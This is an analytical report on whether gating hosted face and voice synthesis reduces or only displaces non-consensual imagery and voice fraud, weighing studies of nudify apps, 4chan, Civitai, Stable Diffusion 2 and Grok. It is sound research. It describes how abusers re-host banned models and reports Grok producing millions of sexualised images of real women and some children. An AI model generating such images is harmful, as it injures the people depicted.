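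ISD's technical survey of the 181 sites covered domain registrations, security certificates, web hosting and payments. It found, for example, that about 58% of them use the network company Cloudflare to deliver their pages. These records identify the company that delivers the web page, but the picture may come from a different machine. The records don't rule out that an operator forwards some uploads to another company's API. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the same distinction between generative models and the websites and apps that make them easy to use. A company that sells model access could therefore have a nudification site among its customers and see only a stream of image requests from a business account.

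Abusers can also use ordinary editing apps. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected 420 apps by searching the Apple and Google stores for "face swap", then tested the 155 that worked and accepted two pictures of the user's choice. They tried to put a computer-generated face on a computer-generated nude body, using four pairs of images that varied sex and skin tone, and did not try to evade filters. About 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's). None of the 155 described itself as a nudification app.

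The audit measures what the apps allow, but not how often people abuse them or whose models the apps run. Still, an ordinary nudity filter on uploads could have blocked these attempts, so many developers evidently had not tried to prevent them.

Apple and Google prohibit apps that create non-consensual sexual images, but the Tech Transparency Project's January 2026 investigation, *Broken Promises*, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could make women appear partly or completely undressed. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that the apps had more than 700 million combined downloads and more than $117 million in revenue. Many of those downloads must have been for harmless editing, so the total indicates how easily people could reach the feature rather than how many used it.

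Both companies removed more than two dozen apps after that investigation. A follow-up, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, examined how the stores' search functions direct users to such apps, and the companies then removed another 22 between them. ISD still found nudification apps through common search terms in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

### Who has the skill to do it

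People who run models themselves need a suitable graphics card, the right files and some patience, but little expertise. Cui and colleagues found two beginner's guides on the board, one for Stable Diffusion and one for Wan, that cover the process from installation to finished output. The Wan guide is a general tutorial with no sexual purpose, and much of it explains how to cut the time per clip from 50 minutes to 5 on home hardware.

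The researchers also gathered 4,216 working links to fine-tuned models. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those were LoRA files that each reproduced one particular person, almost always a famous woman. SDXL has more of these files than any other Stable Diffusion version, which probably explains why it produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. Nobody has published such a file for a typical classmate or colleague, so an abuser targeting one usually starts from a photograph.

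Not everybody who makes sexual images this way is an abuser. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) studied the methods and motives of people who create sexual content with AI. According to Daffalla and colleagues, those creators also worked with open models such as Stable Diffusion. The choice of tool is therefore weak evidence of whether the person depicted has consented or even exists.

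Other people have a target and a photograph but rely on somebody else to run the model. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 such requests on the 4chan board, three quarters of them for people who were not famous. They matched 22.6% to a finished image or video, though the true rate is probably higher because face matching misses some replies. Sixty-one named producer accounts posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one account posted 780. Since 91% of posts were anonymous, nobody knows how many other producers there were. Some of the 61 used their free work to advertise paid commissions on Discord or Telegram, and 17 gave technical advice that could help a requester become a producer.

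Civitai had a paid version of this arrangement, in which users posted "bounties" for images or models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. It confirmed 323 requests for depictions of real people, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were explicitly sexual, but this may be an undercount, because requesters can disguise what they want and arrange the rest in private. Sexual bounties of all kinds paid six dollars on average. Most bounties were for a LoRA instead of a picture, so the buyer received a tool that could produce any number of images.

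The least skilled abusers are what Daffalla and colleagues call "UI-bound", meaning they can do only what the user interface of a website or app offers. In a Tech Policy Press article about a study of 29 undressing apps, Bernard (2025) notes that an unskilled user can often produce an image from one photograph of a face. This group includes many children. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count by Wired and the publication Indicator of publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students.

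Website and app users are probably by far the largest group. The nudification sites' 40 million monthly visitors and the 4chan board's 24,105 items measure different things, but the size of the gap suggests that even a careful study of forum posts describes the habits of an unusually capable minority.

A provider's decisions affect some of these groups more than others. A person with a working copy of Wan needs no provider, and neither does anyone who can persuade that person to help. A website user can only use what the site's operator can obtain. If the operator runs an open-weight model, a hosted provider's access restrictions don't stop the abuse. If the operator or app developer buys access from a hosted provider, that provider can cut off thousands of users by closing one account.

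### Voices

Phone fraud leaves much less evidence than a public image board does. Victims usually have no recording of the call, and those who do still cannot tell which product made the voice.

The best-known case of political deception with a synthetic voice occurred in January 2024, when voters received automated calls imitating President Biden shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Researchers thought the caller had probably used tools from ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells voice cloning as a hosted online service, according to a Wired article cited in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025).

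One case can't establish a pattern, and cases with a known source probably lean towards hosted products, because a company can search its own records for a suspicious clip or check it for a watermark, as Speechify's public endpoint allows. No company has records of a voice cloned on somebody's home computer.

Larger collections of incidents do not establish which tools abusers use. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) assembled 569 incidents from an AI incident database, the FTC and the FBI's complaint centre, plus 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. They mention a school athletic director who fabricated racist remarks in his principal's voice, and criminals who imitated executives to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. They derived 82 risks in six categories, such as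 attacks on authentication and psychological harm, but the categories describe what happened to the victims rather than the software used.

Sharma and colleagues list ElevenLabs and Resemble AI among the widely used commercial voice-cloning products, and Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS among the open-source libraries that people run themselves. They add that recent open models offer state-of-the-art quality on a user's own computer. A fraudster whom a hosted company turns away therefore has alternatives, but this doesn't show how many fraudsters use them.

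It is also unclear how much organised fraud uses cloned voices. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI use in cybercrime communities, found no real discussion of successful commercial fraud with generated voices or video. This finding and the AI-linked losses in the FBI's figures for 2025 could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The FBI total covers much more than cloned voices, and a fraudster with a profitable method has good reason not to describe it on a forum. Someone who impersonates a single relative or head teacher may never visit such a forum.

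A brief search found no measurement of how much voice fraud or political deception is done with hosted products and how much with open-weight models. Police files and providers' abuse records may well contain better evidence than the public sources.

The 4chan figures may not apply to a voice provider's product. The producers on that board make large numbers of explicit images, which most hosted services try to block, so they have a strong reason to run their own models. A fraudster may need only a few ordinary sentences in a stranger's voice, which cost almost nothing to generate and wouldn't be caught by a nudity filter. A hosted service that doesn't ask for proof of the speaker's consent could easily be more convenient for the fraudster than running a model.

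## Whether restrictions reduce misuse or move it elsewhere

Displacement is misuse that moves to another tool or site when it is blocked. Suppose a provider turns away 100 people who each want a sexual image of someone they know. If 40 of them get an equivalent image elsewhere, the displacement rate is 40%, and the refusals prevented 60 images. Critics who say that restrictions only push abusers towards open-weight models are claiming that the rate is close to 100%.

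A search found no study that directly tests whether restrictions reduce misuse or move it elsewhere by following people whom a hosted generator had refused and recording what they did next. Such a study would be hard to run because a provider knows whom it refused but can't see what they do on another company's website or on their own computers. The evidence is therefore only indirect and comes from counting posts, files or images around the time of a change. The changes also affected different parts of the supply chain. Closing a website where people share finished images leaves them with the software that made the images, so its effects may be a poor guide to what happens when a provider takes the software away.

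### MrDeepfakes, a sharing site

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, mostly of famous women, shut down in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two events as a single shock and measures what followed on 4chan and two other sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there.

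The researchers first estimated how each site would have developed without the shock. Website A, for example, has a section for AI fakes and about thirty sections for other pornography, such as material copied from OnlyFans. The synthetic-control method gives the other sections non-negative weights that add up to one. It sets these weights so that the sections' weighted average follows the fakes section as closely as possible before 28 April. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and continued the average for another 23 weeks. The estimated effect of the shock is the gap between that average and the actual number of posts in the fakes section.

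| Site and section | Change in posts per week | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI fakes | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

These are large increases. Over the study period, Website A's fakes section averaged about 1,500 posts a week, Website B's AI section about 900 and the 4chan board about 10,000. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, the researchers found that 86.1% requested synthetic sexual images.

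The last two columns of the table come from placebo tests, which replace an ordinary significance test when only one section has received the treatment. The researchers pretended that the shock had hit each of the other sections in turn and repeated the calculation. For every section, they divided the average squared prediction error after 28 April by the average squared error before it. A high ratio means the section departed from its earlier pattern. On Website A, the fakes section had the highest ratio of the 27 sections, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

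4chan had only ten usable sections, so even ranking first among them gives a p-value of 0.1, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because 0.1 is the lowest value the test could have produced. 4chan's increase is the largest of the three in the table, but it would be safer to treat it as the least certain.

MrDeepfakes was too small to account for the increases, which is a more serious problem with reading them as displacement. In about seven years it accumulated 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or roughly 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained 111.2 newly active contributors a week beyond the estimate, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks, which is hundreds more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. Some of the 2,560 may be the same people counted twice, since a contributor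 who has been silent for two months counts as new again, and some may have been MrDeepfakes viewers who had never posted. Even so, something else probably contributed to the increases.

Better generators are the obvious alternative explanation. Wan, the open-weight model behind most of the sexual videos on 4chan, came out in early 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose steeply that year. The synthetic control can't correct for this. If Website A had become more popular, its OnlyFans section would have grown along with its fakes section, and the method would have subtracted the common growth. But a better video model increases posting only in the fakes section, so the method attributes all of that growth to the shock. The placebo tests show that the fakes section behaved unusually, but not why.

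A single closure also doesn't explain the timing well. Activity on Website A began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the Act or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete risk assessments by 16 March. When they moved the start of the shock to that date, the error ratio for posts rose from 79.1 to 634.9, so the break looks much sharper in March than in late April. A new generator would explain a March increase at least as well as a compliance deadline in another country. On Website B, AI posts fell slightly until mid-June, then rose. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after a separate incident, so the House vote came three days after the board returned.

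The study shows that activity on the three sites kept growing after a major sharing site closed and a federal ban became imminent, so the two events had not shrunk the whole trade by September 2025, when the data end. The study is much weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth. It also doesn't test the Act in full operation, because the Act gave platforms a year to set up removal procedures, and the researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking images down.

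In an older case with a clearer sequence, MrDeepfakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community. People who already make and collect these images can evidently rebuild a place to share them. Neither closure took a generator away from anyone, so a company that controls a generator can't use them to estimate how much misuse its own restrictions would move elsewhere.

### Civitai, a model site

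Civitai, the largest site for sharing models specialised in sexual content, announced stricter content requirements on 23 April 2025. In May, after new regulation and pressure from payment processors, it banned models designed to reproduce real people. Kamachee and colleagues recount that 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to non-consensual AI pornography.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, tracked model files across eight model-hosting sites. They found 23,947 image generators whose own descriptions advertise something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About three quarters of these models are for sexual or nude content, much of it involving invented characters, and 38% reproduce copyrighted characters or other protected material. Only 935 are for imitating real people, so a pattern in the full collection may not hold for deepfake models.

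New listings peaked in April 2025. An archive site that publishes no content rules accounted for 61.87% of that month's models, and 78.91% of those had come from Civitai and were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai's announcement. Together with the 451 new models on Civitai that month, these percentages imply that at least 570 models appeared on the archive in a single day.

Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. A bulk import seems more likely. The archive collects entries from other sites, including all 8,318 of its models in the study. The researchers traced 3,820 of the files to only 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Two of the repositories there hold an identical set of 9,982 files, close to the limit for one folder. People who copy on that scale could import several hundred models in a day without the developers'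 involvement.

If hundreds of developers had independently decided to leave, the move would probably have taken longer and Civitai would have received fewer new models. The study's count of new Civitai models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, though both figures probably omit models that Civitai removed before the researchers collected their data. The one-day spike is good evidence that somebody preserved files in response to the rule change. It does not show that developers moved, let alone the people who use the models.

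Kamachee and colleagues report that members of the deepfake community responded to the May ban by organising to save more than 5,000 models of real people and upload them again to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content created without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Deleting a published model therefore does little to make it unavailable. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had banned but that users could still get through the archive. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual models linked on the 4chan board came through one archive site, and that 63.0% of the models shared that way had disappeared at least once from the site that first published them. These users had no trouble finding an alternative, but users who can find one are probably overrepresented on a forum where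 people exchange such links.

It is harder to say whether the ban reduced abuse, because these studies count surviving files. Someone who browsed Civitai out of curiosity may never have heard of the archive. Civitai also let people train LoRAs on its site, and reported that they trained 446,000 in 2024. An archive can preserve an existing LoRA of an actress, but somebody who wants a new one of a classmate has to train it on a home computer or find another company willing to do it.

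Other companies also make the models easier to run. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the models they studied to the catalogues of two companies that sell image generation through an API, and 1,517 of those came from the archive. Most of the 3,930 have nothing to do with real people, and the researchers couldn't see how often customers use them. But when Civitai deletes a model, its users may still be able to run a copy on another company's servers, so misuse could move there as well as to home computers.

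### Stable Diffusion 2, a generator trained on filtered data

Version 2 of Stability AI's image generator is the usual example of a restriction that worked. The company had trained version 1 on loosely filtered material from the internet, including pornography. For version 2, released in November 2022, it filtered adult content out of the training data. A user could disable the safety filter supplied with version 1 by editing a line of code, but would have to fine-tune version 2 on sexual images to get around the new restriction.

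Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for images labelled with each version of Stable Diffusion, using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". Version 1 had more than 179,345 results, but the exact number is unknown because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 per search. Version 2 had 128. SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, had at least 300,000. The researchers think the company had gone back to training on sexual material by then, although the company didn't say in its technical report whether it had.

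The comparison is as decisive as it looks only if version 2 was popular for other uses. The researchers also counted fine-tuned models and reported the ratio of sexual to non-sexual ones, so the number of non-sexual models can be calculated.

| | Sexual models | Ratio to non-sexual | Implied non-sexual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 900 |
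| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer other models, so most of the difference reflects how few people adopted version 2 for any purpose. The ratio of sexual models to other models still fell by about 60%, from 0.49 to 0.20. That fall is real and in the expected direction, but it is far smaller than the gap between 128 and 179,345. The image counts probably need a similar correction, which would require a count of ordinary images for each version.

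Filtering may also have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people abandoned it because it could not produce sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which suggests that other changes contributed. Kamachee and colleagues accept that the model's architecture or the community's preferences may have contributed.

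Even if the filter explains everything, the people who wanted sexual images still had version 1 on their computers, and they adopted SDXL when it arrived. This is what we would expect if displacement were complete. The episode shows that a developer can make its own model unattractive to abusers, but it can't show that fewer people were abused, because abusers already had a suitable free substitute and knew how to run it.

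Alibaba also reported, in a single sentence without details, that it had filtered sexual material from Wan's training data, but Wan still became the most widely used open-weight model for sexual video. Either the filter was weak or fine-tuning undid it.

Hosting offered better protection in the same period. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2, OpenAI's hosted generator from 2022, to make non-consensual images of individuals on a large scale, although researchers did get some sexual content past its filters. Reports of such images still surged the following year, mostly because of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI kept its own product from adding to the harm, but it could not stop people from making these images with other models.

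### Grok, a hosted generator

The Grok episode is the available case most like the decision an API provider faces, because xAI ran the model and could change what it produced. In December 2025 xAI made it easier to edit pictures by letting X users reply to a post and tell Grok what to change. Anyone could ask Grok to alter a woman's photograph to show her in a bikini, and Grok would publish the result under her post.

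On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

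The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, made the better-known estimate of three million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 images covering the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the group applied that share to the total of 4.6 million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which extrapolates to about 23,000.

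The group's definition matters more than chance error, which is small for a random sample of that size. The group counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position, so the three million include pictures much milder than the nudes on 4chan. Some may also show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves.

Even with that allowance, the episode is the strongest evidence against complete displacement. Stable Diffusion had been free for more than three years by then, and nudification websites offered free sample images. If everyone who wanted to undress strangers in photos had already been using those tools, Grok could only have taken users from them. But a 14-fold increase within days is unlikely to have come entirely from people who would otherwise have used a nudification site. Many were probably joining a public craze that took a one-sentence prompt and no new software.

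Nobody has measured whether other tools lost users in early January, so the size of the net increase is unknown. Visitors to nudification sites could in principle make millions of images in private. Grok's scale also depended on its audience and on the button beneath every photograph on a social network, which a stand-alone API would not have had.

xAI then restored some limits in stages. On 8 or 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say reduced the number of images significantly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) adds that verified users went from 22% of generations to virtually all of them. On 14 January X announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the block also applied to premium subscribers.

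AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images generated from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Most of that second measurement must predate the announced block, so xAI had probably already been adjusting its filters. The total number of images had also dropped, so the number showing people in minimal clothing must have fallen by more than four fifths.

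The best later measurement comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Between 19 February and 27 March, they repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies and collected about two million conversations. In 50,041 of these, Grok had generated an image that they could still retrieve. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 as cases in which a user requested and received a sexualised image of a real person, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526. The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and passed 6% once.

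The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they cannot show how much abuse fell. The January figure includes any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images that showed a real person and matched an explicit request. They also estimated the share of images, not the total number, so no published figure shows how many sexualised images Grok was posting each day by March. The large decrease in January is well supported, but the spring figures show that the limits still let some abuse through more than a month later.

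The 1,526 cases in the same data came from 839 users. Of these, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and just nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases. The other 669 users appeared only once, though some of them surely made requests that the sample missed. If most people try it only once or twice, a refusal may stop many of them, but the nine would probably look for another tool.

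The January limits applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app or website. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the app still generated pictures for people without a subscription. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, more explicit than anything the X account had posted. It had no earlier sample from the app for comparison, so it could not tell whether people had moved there from X. If they had, they would still have been using the same company's model and would not have needed an open-weight one.

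Fontana and colleagues did not track users' activity outside X. Cui and colleagues began collecting from 4chan on 27 January, about two weeks after the block, but without data from before the block they can't show whether Grok users moved there. Researchers could investigate this fairly easily, since 4chan posts are available from a public archive, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used. A similar analysis of weekly requests across January 2026 would at least show whether demand on the board jumped when Grok became stricter.

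### Friction, piracy and FOSTA

With so little direct evidence, both sides argue by comparison with other things people have tried to suppress online. The pessimistic view, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that one company's precautions make no difference once capable models are free. They reply that extra cost, delay or effort stops some people, even if a determined person can get past it. Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill.

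The main comparison is with digital piracy. One cited study found that removing links to pirated films from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. Another found that people bought more legally when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. Users could still find free copies, but a measurable number didn't make the effort.

The comparison supports the general point but not a particular number. Someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy it instead, and the researchers measured those purchases. There is no lawful way to get a nude picture of an unwilling colleague, so the user either stops or tries another abusive tool. That might make people search harder. But having to install software also gives them more time to reconsider, whereas shops compete with pirate sites mainly on price and convenience.

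Search engines also lead users to almost every pirate site, so a change to their results affects most of the market at once. A single API provider controls only one of many sources of synthesis tools. Its refusals should have a smaller effect than the one measured for piracy, unless other providers have similar rules or its product is much easier to use than the alternatives. Grok had that advantage in early January, but a voice or face model with a dozen equally convenient competitors would not.

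Pessimists can point to FOSTA, a 2018 American law against online sex trafficking. Two weeks after Congress passed it and a companion bill, two large websites for sex advertisements stopped operating. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law. Danaher also worked on the piracy research, so the two findings do not come from rival groups of researchers. Friction seems to work in only some markets.

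Sex workers and traffickers had income at stake, so they had a strong reason to find a new site within weeks, whereas someone looking for a free film had much less to lose by giving up. FOSTA also closed places to advertise, which makes it more comparable to the closure of MrDeepfakes than to a generator that starts refusing requests. Research on banned online communities is also mixed. Some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, while other communities regrouped elsewhere.

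Displacement is therefore likely to vary with the abuser. It is probably close to complete for the 4chan producers, who already have working software and an audience. For a teenager who can only use an app with the feature built in, it should be well below 100% unless another app in the store offers the same feature. Operators of commercial nudification sites are closer to the FOSTA advertisers. If a provider cuts one off, the operator will probably switch to an open-weight model, since the business depends on having one that works. Its customers might notice only a few days of downtime.

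None of these cases involves voice cloning, where the same reasoning is less encouraging because restrictions would probably deter casual misuse more than organised fraud. An organised fraud group earns money from each successful call and has staff who can install software, so it would probably replace a hosted voice tool quickly. A student who wants to fake a recording of a head teacher is more likely to use the first website that works, and to give up if it requires the teacher's recorded consent.

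## Estimating what a gate is worth

A provider that restricts access to face or voice synthesis has to guess how much of the misuse it blocks would happen anyway with other tools. The rest is the service's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it.

### The marginal-risk framework

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for the debate over whether developers should publish model parameters. Its structure comes from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, which they apply to non-consensual intimate imagery:

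1. **Identify the threat.** This means naming the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Here the culprits are individuals and online groups who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. **Establish the existing risk without open models.** People had long made fake nudes in Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had used older face-swapping techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
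3. **List the existing defences.** Social media platforms can limit the spread of images, and a non-profit called StopNCII coordinates removals across sites.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and other people can then use the result with far less skill than Photoshop requires. They can also easily get around its guardrails.
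5. **Ask how easily anyone could defend against the new risk.** Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so it is too late to stop them spreading. Action against models tailored for abuse is still feasible.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will continue to misuse the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for intimate imagery and that plausible defences seem difficult. They reached no such conclusion about voice fraud, where they only graded a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone. That paper described the threat clearly but barely compared open models with closed ones or with other technology. Of the seven misuse studies Kapoor and colleagues graded, only the one on CSAM completed all six steps.

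Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models add to a world without them. A hosted provider in 2026 needs to know what its service adds to a world that already has them. The evidence that made open models look risky in 2024 is now a reason to expect less from one company's refusals. But Kapoor and colleagues also advise checking how well an API's safeguards work before treating it as the safer option.

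Developers of large language models have since adopted the idea. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download, it compared their dangerous capabilities with those of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

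Critics mainly object to the choice of baseline. If a company compares each new model with the most dangerous one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify whether their baseline includes modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk before comparing anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges "risk creep" but adds that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. A synthesis provider can reduce risk creep by recording the total misuse on its service each year next to its estimate of how much exceeds the baseline.

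### A formula for one provider

A rough estimate needs only four numbers. The following formula is a new simplification and not part of Kapoor and colleagues' framework:

**harm averted = N × b × (1 − s × r)**

N is the number of attempts at misuse on the service in a given period, assuming all would succeed without the gate, and b is the share the gate blocks. A share s of the blocked users switch to another tool and get what they wanted. The harm they do with the substitute, relative to the harm they would have done with the original, is r. If the substitute's pictures are less convincing and do a fifth less damage, r is 0.8. The result is in units of one average misuse on the service.

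The table uses invented numbers, with 1,000 attempts and a gate that blocks 90% of them.

| s | r | Attempts blocked | Harm that moves elsewhere | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 900 | 144 | 756 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 900 | 432 | 468 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 1.2 | 900 | 1,026 | −126 |

The gate blocks the same number of attempts in every row, so a provider that publishes only its block rate hasn't shown that its gate does any good.

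In the last row the gate makes things worse, because s × r is greater than 1. Since s can't exceed 1, this requires a substitute that is more harmful than the original. The substitute might keep no logs, which makes it harder for the police to trace the abuser, or someone who wanted one picture might install a model at home and make twenty. The gate is most likely to do harm overall when nearly everyone switches. If only 20% of blocked users switch, r has to exceed 5. That is still possible, because r is an average and a few people who start producing images in bulk could raise it considerably.

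A provider can estimate N and b from its own logs and tests, but s and r depend on what people do elsewhere. Nobody has measured s directly for a generator that refuses requests, so it makes sense to run the calculation with both a low and a high value. If the gate is worthwhile in both cases, the provider doesn't need a more precise estimate of s. If the answer changes, the decision depends on a guess about s, and the provider should record that.

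*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists what would have to be true for a company to weaken its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse. Abusers would have to know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily. Both conditions affect s. Abusers would also have to gain nothing from using the two models together, a condition the formula leaves out. For example, someone might make a video on a home computer but need a hosted service for a convincing voice. Refusing to generate the voice could then make the whole fake unconvincing, even though the video model is freely available.

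### The cost to honest customers

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks. The formula has the same gap because it leaves out customers whom a gate wrongly refuses or delays.

Suppose the provider also has 2,000 honest customers. The gate wrongly refuses 100 of them, who lose $2,000 each, and delays the other 1,900, who lose $50 each, for a total of $295,000. That is about $390 for each misuse prevented in the first row of the table, $630 in the second and $6,600 in the third. These numbers are also invented and exclude the provider's own costs. Most people would probably think $390 a low price for sparing someone a fake nude. Some would think the same of $6,600, but at that price the provider should ask whether the money would prevent more harm if spent on faster takedowns or better detection.

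The loss from a wrong refusal also depends on whether the customer has substitutes. A studio that can get the same shot from a competitor next week loses only a week, but other customers may have no alternative. Kamachee and colleagues point out that consensual sexual content requires much the same model capabilities as abusive sexual content, so restrictions on one tend to restrict the other.

The feedback a provider gets is also biased. Refused customers complain and take their money elsewhere, but a woman whose colleague gave up on making a fake of her never finds out. Sales staff will therefore have plenty of evidence that a gate is too strict, while showing that it is too loose will be much harder.

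### Casual and skilled abusers

A single value of s can hide large differences between abusers. Suppose casual users make 800 of the 1,000 attempts, with s at 0.2 and r at 0.8. Skilled users make the other 200, with s at 0.95 and r at 1. If the gate blocks 90% of attempts from both groups, it averts about 605 units of harm from the casual users and 9 from the skilled ones. Even if each skilled misuse did ten times as much damage, the gate would avert only 90 units of harm from the skilled users.

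In the original example, a modest obstacle that discourages casual users provides nearly all of the benefit. If skilled users learn to evade the gate and it blocks only half of their attempts, the harm averted falls by just 4 units. A stricter gate that stopped those users again would recover the 4 units, but every honest customer would have to put up with the extra checks.

The example does not fit a provider that sells only to businesses, because its casual abusers may all be visitors to one nudification website. If the site's operator switches to an open-weight model, s is close to 1 for all of them, however unskilled they are.

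### How far open-weight models have caught up

The value of r depends partly on how good the free substitutes are. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this by asking people to choose between two outputs without knowing which models made them. It converts the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

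Hosted video models had a clear lead in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave the top two 1,211 points each and the best open-weight model, LTX-2.3 Fast, 976. A 235-point gap means viewers should prefer the hosted model about 79% of the time.

In July the Chinese company MiniMax released H3, a video model that anyone can download. By October it was level with the best hosted models at animating a still image, the task closest to making a fake video from somebody's photograph. H3 scores 1,140 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, and the nearest hosted models, FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5, score 1,138 each, a tie given the margins of error. The spring and autumn rankings cover different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate, but hosted models have clearly lost the lead they had in spring.

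Open-weight models in general have not caught up, though abusers need only one good model. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 has 1,133 points, and the only other model above 1,000 is Hyperflow H3, which appears from its name to be a variant. The next best, LTX-2.5 Fast, has 912.

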